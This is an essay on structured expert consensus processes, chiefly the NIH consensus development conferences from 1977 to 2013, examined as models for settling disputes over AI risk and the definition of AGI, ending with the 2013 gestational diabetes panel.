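# Medical and participatory consensus processes as models for judging AI risk

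## What a structured consensus process is, and why definitions divide experts on AI risk

In a structured consensus process, a group weighs evidence and then issues a joint statement. The organizers decide in advance who sits in the group, what evidence it will see, how it will reach decisions and what will happen to dissenting opinions. The US National Institutes of Health began running such processes on medical questions in 1977, and Denmark later used panels of lay citizens. In recent years, researchers and governments have tried several versions on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

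The people who commission these statements, such as a minister deciding whether to restrict a technology, want to know what experts think of its dangers. But the experts disagree, and the commissioners cannot judge the technical arguments unaided. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, universities, industry and national security institutions met in the US Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the organizers' report on the meeting, participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable systems could pose significant risks, but their estimates of when varied widely. Speakers also gave at least three different accounts of what AGI is. Panelists broadly agreed that this confusion makes it harder for policymakers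 to assess the risks and plan for them.

### Open letters and literature reviews

Experts who want to address the public jointly often write an open letter. On November 18, 2026, the day before the AI company Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In three sentences, the signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Below the statement are the signers' names and titles, including those of Nobel laureates and Fields medalists, and a form any visitor can use to ask to sign. Six days after the launch, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

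The letter contains no evidence and no definition of "safe", so a reader who relies on it is relying on the names of its signatories. The Center gave some of its grounds in a separate announcement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them was Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. The list of signatures does not show how many people read the text and declined to sign, and comparing it with other lists does not help. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a different statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary. A reader of both lists still cannot tell what share of the people qualified to judge supports either statement. Letters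 are quick and cheap, and they put a question before the public, which may be all their organizers want, but they are a poor way to find out what experts think.

A literature review has the evidence that a letter lacks. One author or team collects the published work and reports what it contains. The weighing, though, belongs to the reviewers alone, and the people under review get no chance to answer. A table in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) works like a small review of this kind: its authors list published definitions of AGI and assign each a "failure mode", such as "not consistent" or "not feasible". The researchers who wrote those definitions would presumably dispute the verdicts. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the general complaint that surveys of rival definitions describe the disagreement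 without giving a public body any procedure for handling it. (The remedy in that paper, a scoring framework for definitions, has so far had one scorer, its author, who acknowledges that independent tests are still to come.)

### Facts, values and definitions

Experts who disagree about an AI system may disagree about facts, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Tests and trials could provide evidence on this, even if nobody has run them yet. Experts may also disagree about values, such as how much added danger to accept in return for faster medical research, and measurement cannot settle that disagreement. Or they may disagree about definitions, accepting the same account of what the system can do but differing over whether to call it "AGI" or "safe".

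A group that mistakes one kind of disagreement for another will choose the wrong remedy, typically by ordering more tests to settle a dispute about what a word means. Aguilera Briones recalls that in 2023 a research team announced it had observed "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Other researchers largely accepted the account of what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, which further experiments on the model could not have settled.

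In practice, the kinds are mixed. "Intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, and Aguilera Briones compares it to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, words such as "art" or "democracy" that people keep disputing because to define them is also to rank things. People who argue over the definition of AGI may therefore also be disagreeing, without saying so, about which human abilities deserve respect or which dangers deserve attention first.

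### Banning the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers has a practical test for sorting these out. His paper *Verbal Disputes* starts from a story by William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Some bystanders argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what they mean by "go round". The man passes north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he never passes in front of it and then behind it. Once the bystanders all accept both of these facts, they have nothing left to argue about.

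Chalmers turns the story into a method. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about, where agreeing on it would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original question too. The dispute is substantive if they find such a sentence, and about the word if they don't. People who argue over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree about what he did with a knife, but people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they drop "planet". Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that no other vocabulary can replace them; "good" may be one. For questions of the form "What is X?", he suggests replacing X with two new terms, X1 and X2, one for each party's meaning, and asking what the parties still disagree about.

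Suppose a psychometrician and a labor economist dispute whether AGI exists. The psychometrician follows *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides these into ten abilities, adapts the tests that psychologists use on people, and gives each ability ten points out of a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and its successor GPT-5 scored 57, with zero for storing new long-term memories. To the economist, AGI means AI that can do most paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter has a definition of this type, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) calls it the most economically oriented definition in use. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes this idea from its own definition. Its test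 leaves out physical skills and is not offered as a direct predictor of automation, and the paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

Now imagine a model that earns full marks on the ten abilities while people still do most paid jobs better. The psychometrician announces that AGI exists and the economist denies it. Ban "AGI" and "human-level AI", and the conversation might go like this:

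| Claim, without the banned words | Psychometrician | Economist | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The model outperforms people at most paid work | No | No | Nothing |
| Within five years of passing the tests, such models will do most paid work | Yes | No | A disagreement about facts |
| If mass unemployment is possible but unlikely, governments should pay now to prepare for it | Yes | No | A disagreement about values |

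The two experts agreed on the current state of the model. Strictly speaking, their dispute was not about the five-year forecast either, since settling it would not make them agree that AGI exists today. Chalmers still counts it as a gain when the ban leads people to a related, real disagreement. A minister would learn far more from the forecast than from a vote on whether AGI has arrived.

Published definitions of AGI give different verdicts on the same claim. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against six published approaches, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, but definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing and efficiency at learning new skills did not. The economic definition could not be applied without data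 on whether AI was replacing workers, and the sixth approach does not allow yes-or-no verdicts on AGI. Models have improved a great deal since, so the individual verdicts may be out of date.

The test is harder to apply to public claims, because the people who make them often don't define the word, which leaves nothing to put in the banned word's place. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither man specified a definition or a test.

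Sometimes the parties have to ban a second word. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. Two experts can accept both figures and still disagree about which is the model's score, because they disagree about whether the adapter is part of "the model". If they stop using that word too, they can ask a factual question, which is whether a system that relies on such aids will cope with long projects. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a related aid, feeding a model ever longer texts to make up for its inability to store memories, would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Anyone can check that prediction against newer systems.

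The ban also exposes false agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that the people behind the letter about Anthropic "disagree on almost everything". They include the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. If each had to say what is wrong with Anthropic without using "safe", their answers might well differ.

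*Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a book chapter on Chalmers’s method, grants that banning words is helpful but objects that he has no theory of what keeps a conversation on the same topic once its words change, and that he assumes speakers control what their words mean. The second objection matters for public statements because a panel that prints its own definition of AGI on the first page cannot make newspapers, investors or courts read the word that way.

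### Definitions for a purpose

Panels should not dismiss definitional disputes. Chalmers himself points out that in law and in contracts, a ruling on a word can decide whether someone has committed a crime or owes money. He advises asking what purpose a term has to serve instead of what the thing really is, since different purposes call for different boundaries.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once treated AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is useless to researchers because, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. It has some advantages in a contract, since accountants can measure profit and lawyers need not debate the nature of mind. The ten-ability score shows researchers where a system is weak, but Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable,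 that different graders may arrive at different totals, and that a system could score 90 and still be crippled by having no long-term memory. Researchers can accept these limits, but a company whose legal duties began at a score of 100 would contest every point. OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have given up on the problem. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that a fixed term has replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract, and that Brockman now treats AGI as more of a spiritual concept.

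Security officials need yet another kind of definition. At the Capitol meeting, one speaker described AGI as scalable general cognitive labor, another as "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third as a system able to "automate the process of automation". Each speaker described AGI by the capability that worried them. The Federation of American Scientists sensibly listed, as an option for government, thresholds tied to particular dangers rather than academic benchmarks, such as the ability to automate research or to operate for long periods without supervision.

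People's purposes in defining AGI are tied to their interests. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when a company can announce that it has arrived, and that announcement can move share prices and trigger regulation. A definition can be correct even if the firm that wrote it profits from it, but such a definition is a weak candidate for a public standard.

### Credible and contestable

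A joint statement by experts is credible when its panel, evidence and procedure give outsiders reason to rely on it. Agreement alone is not enough, because researchers may agree only because they share a bias or a common enemy, as the philosopher Boaz Miller notes. His paper *When is consensus knowledge based?* argues that outsiders may infer knowledge from agreement only when knowledge is the best explanation of it. Three conditions must hold together: the parties use the same evidential standards and basic concepts, varied lines of evidence seem to point the same way, and the group is socially diverse. All of these are matters of degree. The open letter about Anthropic does well on diversity but shows little sign of shared concepts. Unresolved disagreement over definitions weakens any joint statement on that same condition, because people who mean different things by a sentence have not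 agreed on much by endorsing it.

A statement is contestable when it shows its definitions, evidence, votes and dissent, so that an outsider can challenge a particular step and have it reviewed. It needs to show votes and dissent because a unanimous text can hide disagreement. On the account Miller adopts from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a group holds a view when its members have jointly committed to letting it stand as the group's position, even if individual members privately disagree.

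A definition can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. The Capitol meeting brought together well-placed people from several fields, which lends its conclusions some credibility. But it took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers, and the published policy options "do not imply endorsement by any individual participant". A reader who doubts that participants "broadly agreed" cannot find out how many did, or who disagreed and why. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, describe their tests in enough detail for other people to grade a system themselves and dispute a score, but they give no one the duty to hear the dispute. Aguilera Briones wants every public definition to state who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks the certifier and who has the authority to revise it.

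## The consensus program of the US National Institutes of Health, 1977 to 2013

In the 1970s American hospitals were adopting new technology quickly, costs were rising, and doctors differed widely in how they treated the same illness. Donald Fredrickson, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, thought scientists should help judge which treatments worked. In September 1977 NIH held its first consensus development conference, on detecting breast cancer. In this format, a panel hears experts in public and writes a joint statement within days.

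According to *Consensus Development*, a historical note on the program, its planners distinguished two kinds of agreement. "Technical" consensus concerned whether a treatment was safe and effective, while "interface" consensus also covered cost, law and ethics. NIH took on only the technical questions. The planners defined "consensus" as the collective opinion of most of those concerned, rather than unanimity, but in practice panels behaved as if it required unanimity.

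### One conference, step by step

The procedure stabilized after about five years of experiment. Baratz described it in detail in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* (1990), written for a review by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health.

One of NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, usually suggested the topic, and the program's office checked it against four criteria. The topic had to matter to public health. It had to involve a scientific controversy that a conference might clear up, or a gap between what researchers knew and what doctors did. Enough evidence had to exist to answer the conference's questions. Finally, the outcome could not depend mainly on the panelists' impressions or value judgments.

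The process, including the choice of topic, usually took 12 to 15 months, though planning could take as little as five. A planning committee of NIH staff, two or three outside experts and the future panel chair drafted the questions and conference program and proposed speakers and panelists. Most later complaints about bias can be traced to this committee. The committee normally set four to six questions about whether the technology worked, what its risks were, which patients should have it and what research should come next. The NIH guidelines called for questions that the speakers' data could answer, worded so that anyone could see whether the panel had reached agreement.

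The panel had between nine and 16 members. They included researchers, doctors who used the technology, statisticians or epidemiologists, and members of the public such as lawyers, ethicists and patients. Federal employees could not serve. The panelists received the results of a literature search about three months before the conference and summaries of the talks at least a month before it. The chair gave each question to a small group, which outlined an answer in note form.

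The panel met privately the day before the conference opened. For the first day and a half of the conference, speakers presented evidence in talks of 15 to 30 minutes to an audience of 200 to 1,100 people. After every hour of talks, the panel and then the audience questioned them for about half an hour. The panelists started drafting on the first evening, and on the second afternoon they met in closed session until they agreed on a text, sometimes into the early hours. Staff from the program and the sponsoring institute sat in to check figures and enforce the rules, one of which barred recommendations aimed at particular people or agencies.

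On the third morning the chair read the draft aloud, and anyone in the room could object. The panel withdrew to consider the objections, revised the text and met the press that afternoon. Members had about two more weeks to ask for changes, most of which concerned style. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published most of the statements.

NIH's child health institute ran a slower version of the consensus conference. Its panels first met 12 to 18 months before the public meeting, and in that time they wrote a fully referenced draft report and circulated it for written comment. Each conference cost about $275,000. The ordinary version cost less, probably about $116,000.

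### From balanced to neutral panels

In its early years NIH appointed balanced panels, with equal numbers of advocates from each side of the dispute. It later moved to neutral panels, whose members were qualified to weigh the evidence but had published no position on the question. Staff checked for published positions by searching the literature for each candidate's name. *Format and Conduct of Consensus Development Conferences*, McGlynn, Kosecoff and Brook's comparison of ten programs in nine countries, attributes the change to meetings of balanced panels "degenerating into unconstructive debate".

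Each type of panel has an obvious weakness. Members of a balanced panel know the subject but may never reach a compromise worth stating. A neutral panel can act like a jury, but its members may not have time to learn enough about a complicated technology. Some countries took neutrality further than NIH did. In Britain, for example, organizers once picked a neurosurgeon to chair a panel on heart bypass operations.

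NIH's test of neutrality was also rather narrow. A literature search can show that a doctor has published nothing about a treatment, but not that the doctor has no opinion of it or nothing to gain from it. Because neutral panelists rely on what the speakers tell them, whoever picks the speakers has a good deal of power over the result.

Itzhak Jacoby, a former officer of the program, thought NIH had left out the part of the procedure that would have dealt with this. According to Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, Fredrickson modeled the program on the "Science Court", a 1970s proposal for settling technical disputes in public policy. Advocates for each side would have reduced their cases to statements of fact and accepted or challenged each other's statements. They would then have cross-examined each other on the challenged ones before impartial scientists acting as judges.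 NIH kept the judges but dropped the cross-examination, so speakers gave talks, as at any scientific meeting, and had no formal chance to question one another. Jacoby writes that at a 1985 conference on chemotherapy for breast cancer, only the case in favor was well represented.

Jacoby's point is a good one, because it means an organizer doesn't have to choose between informed partisans and open-minded outsiders. The partisans can testify and the outsiders can sit on the panel. But this only works if both sides are present and can challenge each other.

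### The questions nobody asked

Paul Wortman and Amiram Vinokur of the University of Michigan classified the questions from 12 conferences held between 1980 and 1982. Baratz reports that only 5 of the 84 questions concerned economic, legal or ethical matters. NIH had intended to keep such questions few. Congress had created a separate National Center for Health Care Technology in 1978 to address them, but budget cuts halted the center's work in 1981.

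Wortman, Vinokur and their colleague Lee Sechrest also studied eight conferences in depth, observing five of them live, and reviewed the records of nearly all the 33 held by then. They concluded that the biggest threat to the program's credibility was bias in the choice of questions and panelists, and that the format could not properly handle the controversial issues NIH had designed it for.

One of their examples was the conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness. Doctors suspected a link with aspirin, but the planners left it off the list of questions because they thought scientists could not yet say whether the link was real. The audience raised it anyway, some panelists were worried too, and the panel added a short passage on it. Within a year the Centers for Disease Control made a fairly definitive statement about the link. The planners had applied their evidence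 criterion correctly, but parents needed advice on aspirin even if the evidence was incomplete.

The panel at the 1983 conference on liver transplants ruled on whether the operation was "experimental" or a "therapy" without discussing what the label would be used for. In 1980 staff at the responsible NIH institute had described transplantation as "still largely an experimental procedure", but Congress and the press, moved by the cases of sick children, pushed for a conference anyway. Officially the panel had only technical questions to answer. But the sociologists Gerald Markle and Daryl Chubin pointed out that insurers were unlikely to pay for an "experimental" procedure, whereas a successful "therapy" would have a claim to public money. The label therefore affected who could get a transplant, and two doctors who agreed on the survival figures could still disagree about which label to use.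 Markle and Chubin thought that money and ethics had shaped the statement without the panelists admitting it, and perhaps without their noticing.

Jacoby regards the same conference as one of the program's best. The panelists received a careful analysis of the evidence well in advance, and both sides had good speakers. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for the elderly, was waiting for an answer and agreed to cover transplants soon afterward. Both accounts can be right, because the conference gave Medicare a usable answer at the right time, but the panel did not write down its reasoning about cost and need, so readers of the statement could not challenge it.

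### Cholesterol, 1984

The following year, a panel considered whether lowering blood cholesterol prevents heart disease. Its members recommended that nearly all Americans (men, women and children from the age of two) eat less total fat, saturated fat and cholesterol.

The panel relied partly on a large trial in which men at high risk of heart disease took either cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, or a placebo. The risk of a heart attack or death from heart disease was 19 percent lower in the drug group. The risk of dying from any cause was only slightly lower, a difference that chance could explain. More men in the drug group died violently or in accidents, but the investigators could not connect these deaths with the drug and attributed the difference to chance.

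Basing the recommendation on this trial requires assuming that lowering cholesterol by diet works like lowering it with a drug; that women, children and healthy men respond as high-risk men did; and that the change of diet is safe over a lifetime, starting as early as age two. The physician Edward Ahrens called these "unjustifiable extrapolations", Baratz reports, and the journalist Gina Kolata questioned them in *Science*.

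The panel also had evidence that populations with higher cholesterol have more heart disease, and studies of migrants showed a similar link. Ahrens acknowledged that the panelists had relied on this evidence and on considerations of public health, but he objected because he wanted clinical trials. Someone on the other side could reply that a trial of a diet from the age of two to old age would finish too late to help the people asking for advice. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much proof a panel needs before it advises a whole country, as well as about cholesterol. Shared standards of evidence are one of the philosopher Boaz Miller's conditions for treating agreement as a sign of knowledge.

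The British cardiologist Michael Oliver attacked the procedure itself. He thought the panel had been biased against cholesterol from the start, had too little time, and had forced a consensus where there was none. He suggested instead that a small group spend two years on a review, or that experts meet for a full week. Jacoby adds that most of the speakers favored lowering cholesterol, which made the outcome predictable and so less believable.

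The panel's advice might have been sound despite these objections, but the format gave critics little information for assessing it. In the statements that McGlynn and colleagues reviewed, panels had made little or no reference to the literature behind their findings. A doctor who accepted the advice for middle-aged men with high cholesterol but doubted it for toddlers needed to see which parts rested on trial evidence and which on the panel's judgment.

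### Mammography, 1997

Critics accused the cholesterol panel of going beyond the evidence. Thirteen years later, another panel faced a worse backlash for refusing to go beyond it. The National Cancer Institute had stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties in 1993, and in January 1997 NIH convened a panel to review newer results. The panel concluded that the data did not justify recommending mammograms for all women in their forties. It said that each woman should decide for herself and that insurers should pay for those who chose the test. Two members later dissented and wrote a minority report in favor of screening.

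Richard Klausner, the National Cancer Institute's director, asked the institute's advisory board to reconsider the question. On February 4 the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a nonbinding resolution urging the board to consider recommending mammograms for women in their forties. In March the board voted 17 to 1 to advise women in that age group at average risk to have a mammogram every one to two years, and the institute adopted that advice.

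The evidence had barely changed in those two months. Screening women in their forties may save some lives, but it also causes false alarms, biopsies and needless worry for many more women than it saves. How many false alarms to accept for each life saved is a question of values. The program's fourth criterion should have kept that question away from the panel, or at least separated it from the factual ones. By telling each woman to decide for herself, the panel in effect left that judgment to her. Many people heard this as advice against mammograms, and senators could oppose it without disputing any of the numbers.

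The panel's statements were never government policy, so neither Congress nor the institute had to follow them. Still, the institute would have been in a stronger position if it had promised before the conference to explain in writing any departure from the panel's conclusion.

### Whether doctors changed what they did

NIH hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out whether the conferences had any effect. In Kanouse, Brook and colleagues (1989), *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment*, the RAND team looked at what doctors knew and thought as well as what they did. For the part on practice, the researchers went through the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State, and checked their treatment against the recommendations of four panels. They compared two separate years before each conference with a year that began nine months after it.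 Sox, in *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*, gives these results for four of the recommendations:

| Recommendation | Year starting two years before | Year starting one year before | Year starting nine months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer: remove the breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Breast cancer: test the tumor for estrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
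| Previous cesarean, low risk: allow a trial of labor | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| Unstable angina: X-ray the coronary arteries at the first admission | 14% | 29% | 24% |

The researchers found a significant increase after the conference, compared with the whole period before it, only for the estrogen test, and even there most of the rise had come before the conference. The figure for trials of labor nearly tripled, but the researchers could not distinguish this from an existing trend. Across all the recommendations they studied, change was slower after the conferences than before. For 6 of 11 criteria, doctors followed the advice in fewer than half of cases.

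These results come from ten hospitals in one state, and RAND had no comparison group because the statements went out to the whole country at once. The results also need to be compared with the effects of other published research. Sox cites a review by the physician Harvey Fineberg, who looked for evidence that published clinical trials and similar assessments had changed practice. Of 28 studies, ten were usable, and only two offered strong evidence of an effect. If a randomized trial seldom changes medical practice by itself, a panel should not be judged harshly when its statement doesn't either.

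Some of the failure was due to timing. By the time a panel advised surgeons to abandon the Halsted radical mastectomy, an older and more disfiguring operation, most had already done so. CT scanners were in wide use before the 1981 conference on them. The philosopher Miriam Solomon later based a broader objection to the format on this tendency to come late. Baratz reports that RAND advised checking what doctors were doing before choosing a topic. The RAND team thought the 1980 conference on cesarean births had reached doctors better than other conferences because it addressed something doctors already saw as a problem.

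In November 1992, the Office of Inspector General at NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), sent a survey to the heads of family medicine, neurology and oncology at every US medical school, and 267 of the 347 replied. The office reported in *The NIH Consensus Development Program* (1994) that 52 percent of respondents had sponsored teaching for doctors that covered a recent panel's findings. The share was 77 percent in oncology but 30 percent in family medicine, where 27 percent of respondents had never heard of the program. Among those who knew of the program, 93 percent had at least some respect for its findings.

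The program was well regarded by specialists but little known among the family doctors who see most patients first. Its influence was clearest in the liver case, when an insurer needed the answer to make a decision. This suggests that a sponsor should commission a statement after finding a reader who has to act on the answer.

### Complaints, replies and reforms

Hardly anyone outside the program defended the night session. One department head, who had chaired a conference, told the inspector general's staff that minority opinions got lost in the rush to finish sometime after midnight. McGlynn and colleagues suspected that some panelists agreed because they were too tired to keep disagreeing. Department heads in the wider survey were less critical. Asked whether two and a half days gave a panel enough time, 31 percent of those who knew the program agreed strongly and 39 percent somewhat,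 while only 13 percent chose the two lowest ratings. The inspector general's staff treated everyone who had not agreed strongly as a possible obstacle to the program. That seems harsh, but most of these people had never sat on a panel, and the report mentions two with inside experience who both found the time too short.

Organizers could have run the conferences differently. British panels worked for 21 hours over three days and went home at night. The Michigan evaluators wanted NIH's panelists to write drafts before the conference, as the child health institute's panels did. The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Function* (1990) disagreed, warning that a panel that already has a draft may seem to have prejudged the question. The institute's committee preferred that staff prepare the evidence in advance, with statistical summaries where possible, and that panelists keep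 their conclusions open. That division of labor seems better, because most of the work that takes months is gathering and checking studies.

The complaint about suppressed dissent has firmer support. Although the founders had defined consensus as the opinion of most, NIH's panels took no formal votes, and McGlynn and colleagues found that nearly all the countries they compared seemed to expect unanimity without saying so. By 1990 NIH had held more than 75 conferences, and only two had produced statements with minority opinions. Perhaps the panelists did agree, since NIH had chosen people without strong views, but without a vote nobody can tell whether they were all convinced or a large minority gave in because they were tired.

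The Institute of Medicine committee recommended that each panel adopt an agreement rule, a test set beforehand for what counts as agreement, and print both the rule and the result. Researchers had already suggested several such rules. A panel could adopt any conclusion that a fixed percentage of members supported, drop any that a fixed percentage strongly opposed, or have members rate each conclusion from 1 to 5 and keep those averaging at least 3. The committee also wanted a panel member to play devil's advocate, and wanted every statement either to include the minority's reasons or to note that there was no minority. The committee reported its own disagreement too. Its members were split on whether a panel's chair should also help plan the conference, with a majority in favor.

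The committee similarly proposed that panels grade each study, from randomized trials at the top to expert opinion at the bottom, so that outsiders could see how the panelists had used the evidence. Readers with different standards could then apply them to the same studies. The committee conceded that any simple grading scheme is arbitrary, but this one would have helped in the cholesterol debate. Ahrens and the panel might still have disagreed about the diet of two-year-olds, but everyone would have known the grade of the evidence in dispute.

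Critics had predicted from early on that panels would produce "bland generalities". Jacoby gives an example from 1992, when a panel endorsed keyhole surgery for removing the gallbladder as safe in competent hands. Surgeons everywhere were just learning the operation, and the panel did not tell patients how to find a competent one. NIH's guidelines did encourage panels to recommend specific actions for specific groups of patients. In two cases organizers brought in a science writer to help, but the panelists would not accept outside editing. Critics of the cholesterol panel, however, objected because its advice was so definite. A panel can be both specific and cautious if it grades its evidence, gives firm advice where the trials are good, and marks the rest as judgment.

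The charge that insiders ran the conferences arose partly because NIH's staff often chose panelists and speakers from among their own acquaintances. In unprompted comments to the HHS Office of Inspector General, 10 percent of the department heads who knew the program questioned the credentials or independence of its panelists and speakers. Family doctors complained that research specialists were writing advice for practices they knew little about. The Public Health Service, which then included NIH, replied that such views, "while sincerely held, may be inaccurate or based on out-of-date information". The inspector general's office answered that earlier evaluators, some of them paid by NIH, had raised the same concerns.

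The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Structure* (1990) proposed an outside advisory council that included doctors, insurers, industry and the public, and an outside chair for each planning committee. It also recommended that NIH cover economic, social and ethical questions, if necessary with a second panel that would issue its own statement alongside the medical one. Because these changes would cost more, it advised NIH to hold fewer conferences if it could not find the money. Three years later, Jacoby wrote that NIH had still not adopted the main proposals on scope, outside participation and the preparation of evidence.

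NIH eventually adopted some reforms. By about 2012, according to NIH's *FAQs*, an outside research center prepared a systematic review of the literature for every panel. Staff kept the sponsoring institutes, which had once sat in on the drafting, away from the panel throughout. Panelists could have no financial or career interest in the topic. The program labeled any statement more than five years old "historical". NIH had also replaced the criterion about value judgments with one about whether a topic concerned a variety of interested groups.

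These changes addressed much of the complaint about insiders and some of the complaint about haste, but they did less for anyone who wanted to challenge a result. NIH published the evidence review on the last day of the conference, the same day public comment closed, so the audience had to respond to the draft statement without having studied the review. NIH did not review the statement afterward, though on rare occasions it held a new conference on the subject. An outsider who found a mistake could write to a journal, but nobody at NIH had a duty to answer.

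### Why NIH closed the program

NIH held more than 75 conferences in the program's first dozen years, but only about one a year by the end. It retired the program in 2013, by which time panels had issued more than 160 statements. One of the last panels ruled that year on how to diagnose diabetes in pregnancy.

According to the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program* page, few organizations were reviewing medical evidence when the program began, but many now do, including the US Preventive Services Task Force, the National Academies and the Cochrane Collaboration. Professional bodies had used the panels' statements to write their own guidelines, and other countries had copied the format, so NIH could fairly claim that the program had achieved its purpose.

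That explanation accounts for the reviewing of evidence better than for the public hearing, in which outsiders listened to experts disagree and then had to write a joint statement. *Between Bench and Bedside*, a 2018 history of the program, places more weight on politics. It presents the conferences as an unusual attempt to depoliticize medical research and practice, by administrators who wanted to bring new findings to doctors without appearing to regulate them. The senators who voted on mammograms had shown how hard it was to keep politics out. NIH's replacement program, Pathways to Prevention, has the easier task of identifying what researchers still need to find out.

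## Defining gestational diabetes: an NIH panel rules on a disputed definition

In March 2013, one of NIH's last consensus panels had to decide what counts as gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that develops in pregnancy in women who have never had diabetes. It is associated with high blood pressure in the mother, cesarean delivery and low blood sugar in the newborn. Up to half of the women who have it later develop type 2 diabetes. Doctors treat it with advice on diet, regular blood-sugar checks and, if necessary, drugs.

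The risk of complications rises steadily with blood sugar, and there is no level at which the danger suddenly starts. Blood sugar measurements therefore do not show where to set the threshold for diagnosing gestational diabetes. Whatever threshold doctors choose, some women will be diagnosed even though their risk is barely higher than that of women just below it.

### One test or two

Most American doctors used a two-step approach. A woman drinks 50 grams of glucose without fasting first and gives a blood sample an hour later. If her blood glucose is high, she comes back, fasting, for a three-hour test with 100 grams of glucose and four blood samples. She has gestational diabetes if the glucose level is too high in at least two of the four. The limits derive from criteria that two researchers proposed in 1964. According to NIDDK, NIH's diabetes institute, those criteria were based on the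 mother's risk of developing diabetes later, not on the outcome of the pregnancy.

In the rival one-step approach, every woman fasts, drinks 75 grams of glucose and gives three blood samples over two hours. One high value is enough for a diagnosis. The International Association of Diabetes and Pregnancy Study Groups proposed this version in 2010, after a study of about 25,000 women in nine countries measured how complications increase with blood sugar. *Australasian Diabetes in Pregnancy Society (ADIPS) 2025 consensus recommendations* (Sweeting, Hare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the association considered setting the diagnostic limits where the odds of complications reached 1.5, 1.75 or 2 times the odds at average blood sugar. The data did not determine which to use. The association chose 1.75, which gave a fasting limit of 92 milligrams per deciliter.

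According to *NIH Panel Supports Status Quo for Gestational Diabetes Testing* (Rollins, 2013), the American Diabetes Association and the National Academy of Clinical Biochemistry had endorsed the one-step test, while the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) had endorsed the two-step approach.

Of every 1,000 pregnant women, the two-step approach would diagnose 50 to 60 with gestational diabetes and the one-step approach 150 to 200, according to estimates in the panel's statement, VanDorsten, Dodson and colleagues' *NIH consensus development conference* (2013). Between 90 and 150 women would therefore be diagnosed only under the one-step approach. Doctors across the country were already diagnosing the condition in more than 240,000 pregnancies a year, according to NIH's *Panel supports maintaining the current diagnostic approach for gestational diabetes mellitus* (2013),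 so even a doubling would add about 240,000 patients annually.

If both sides stopped using the words "gestational diabetes", as Chalmers advises, they would still disagree about whether doctors should treat those 90 to 150 women. That disagreement is partly about the facts, namely whether treatment helps them, and partly about how much medical attention is worth accepting for a given benefit. A panel can therefore judge a threshold by its consequences, even when there is no natural cutoff.

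### The panel's questions and its answer

NIH gave the panel seven questions, which NICHD, its child health institute, published in advance. The first five covered how earlier groups had chosen their thresholds, how each approach affected patients, doctors and the health system, how women at each level fared without treatment, whether treatment helped them, and what harm it did. The sixth was which approach to recommend, "given all of the above", and the seventh was what research was missing. The panel avoided the mistake of the 1983 liver transplant panel by considering the consequences before choosing an approach.

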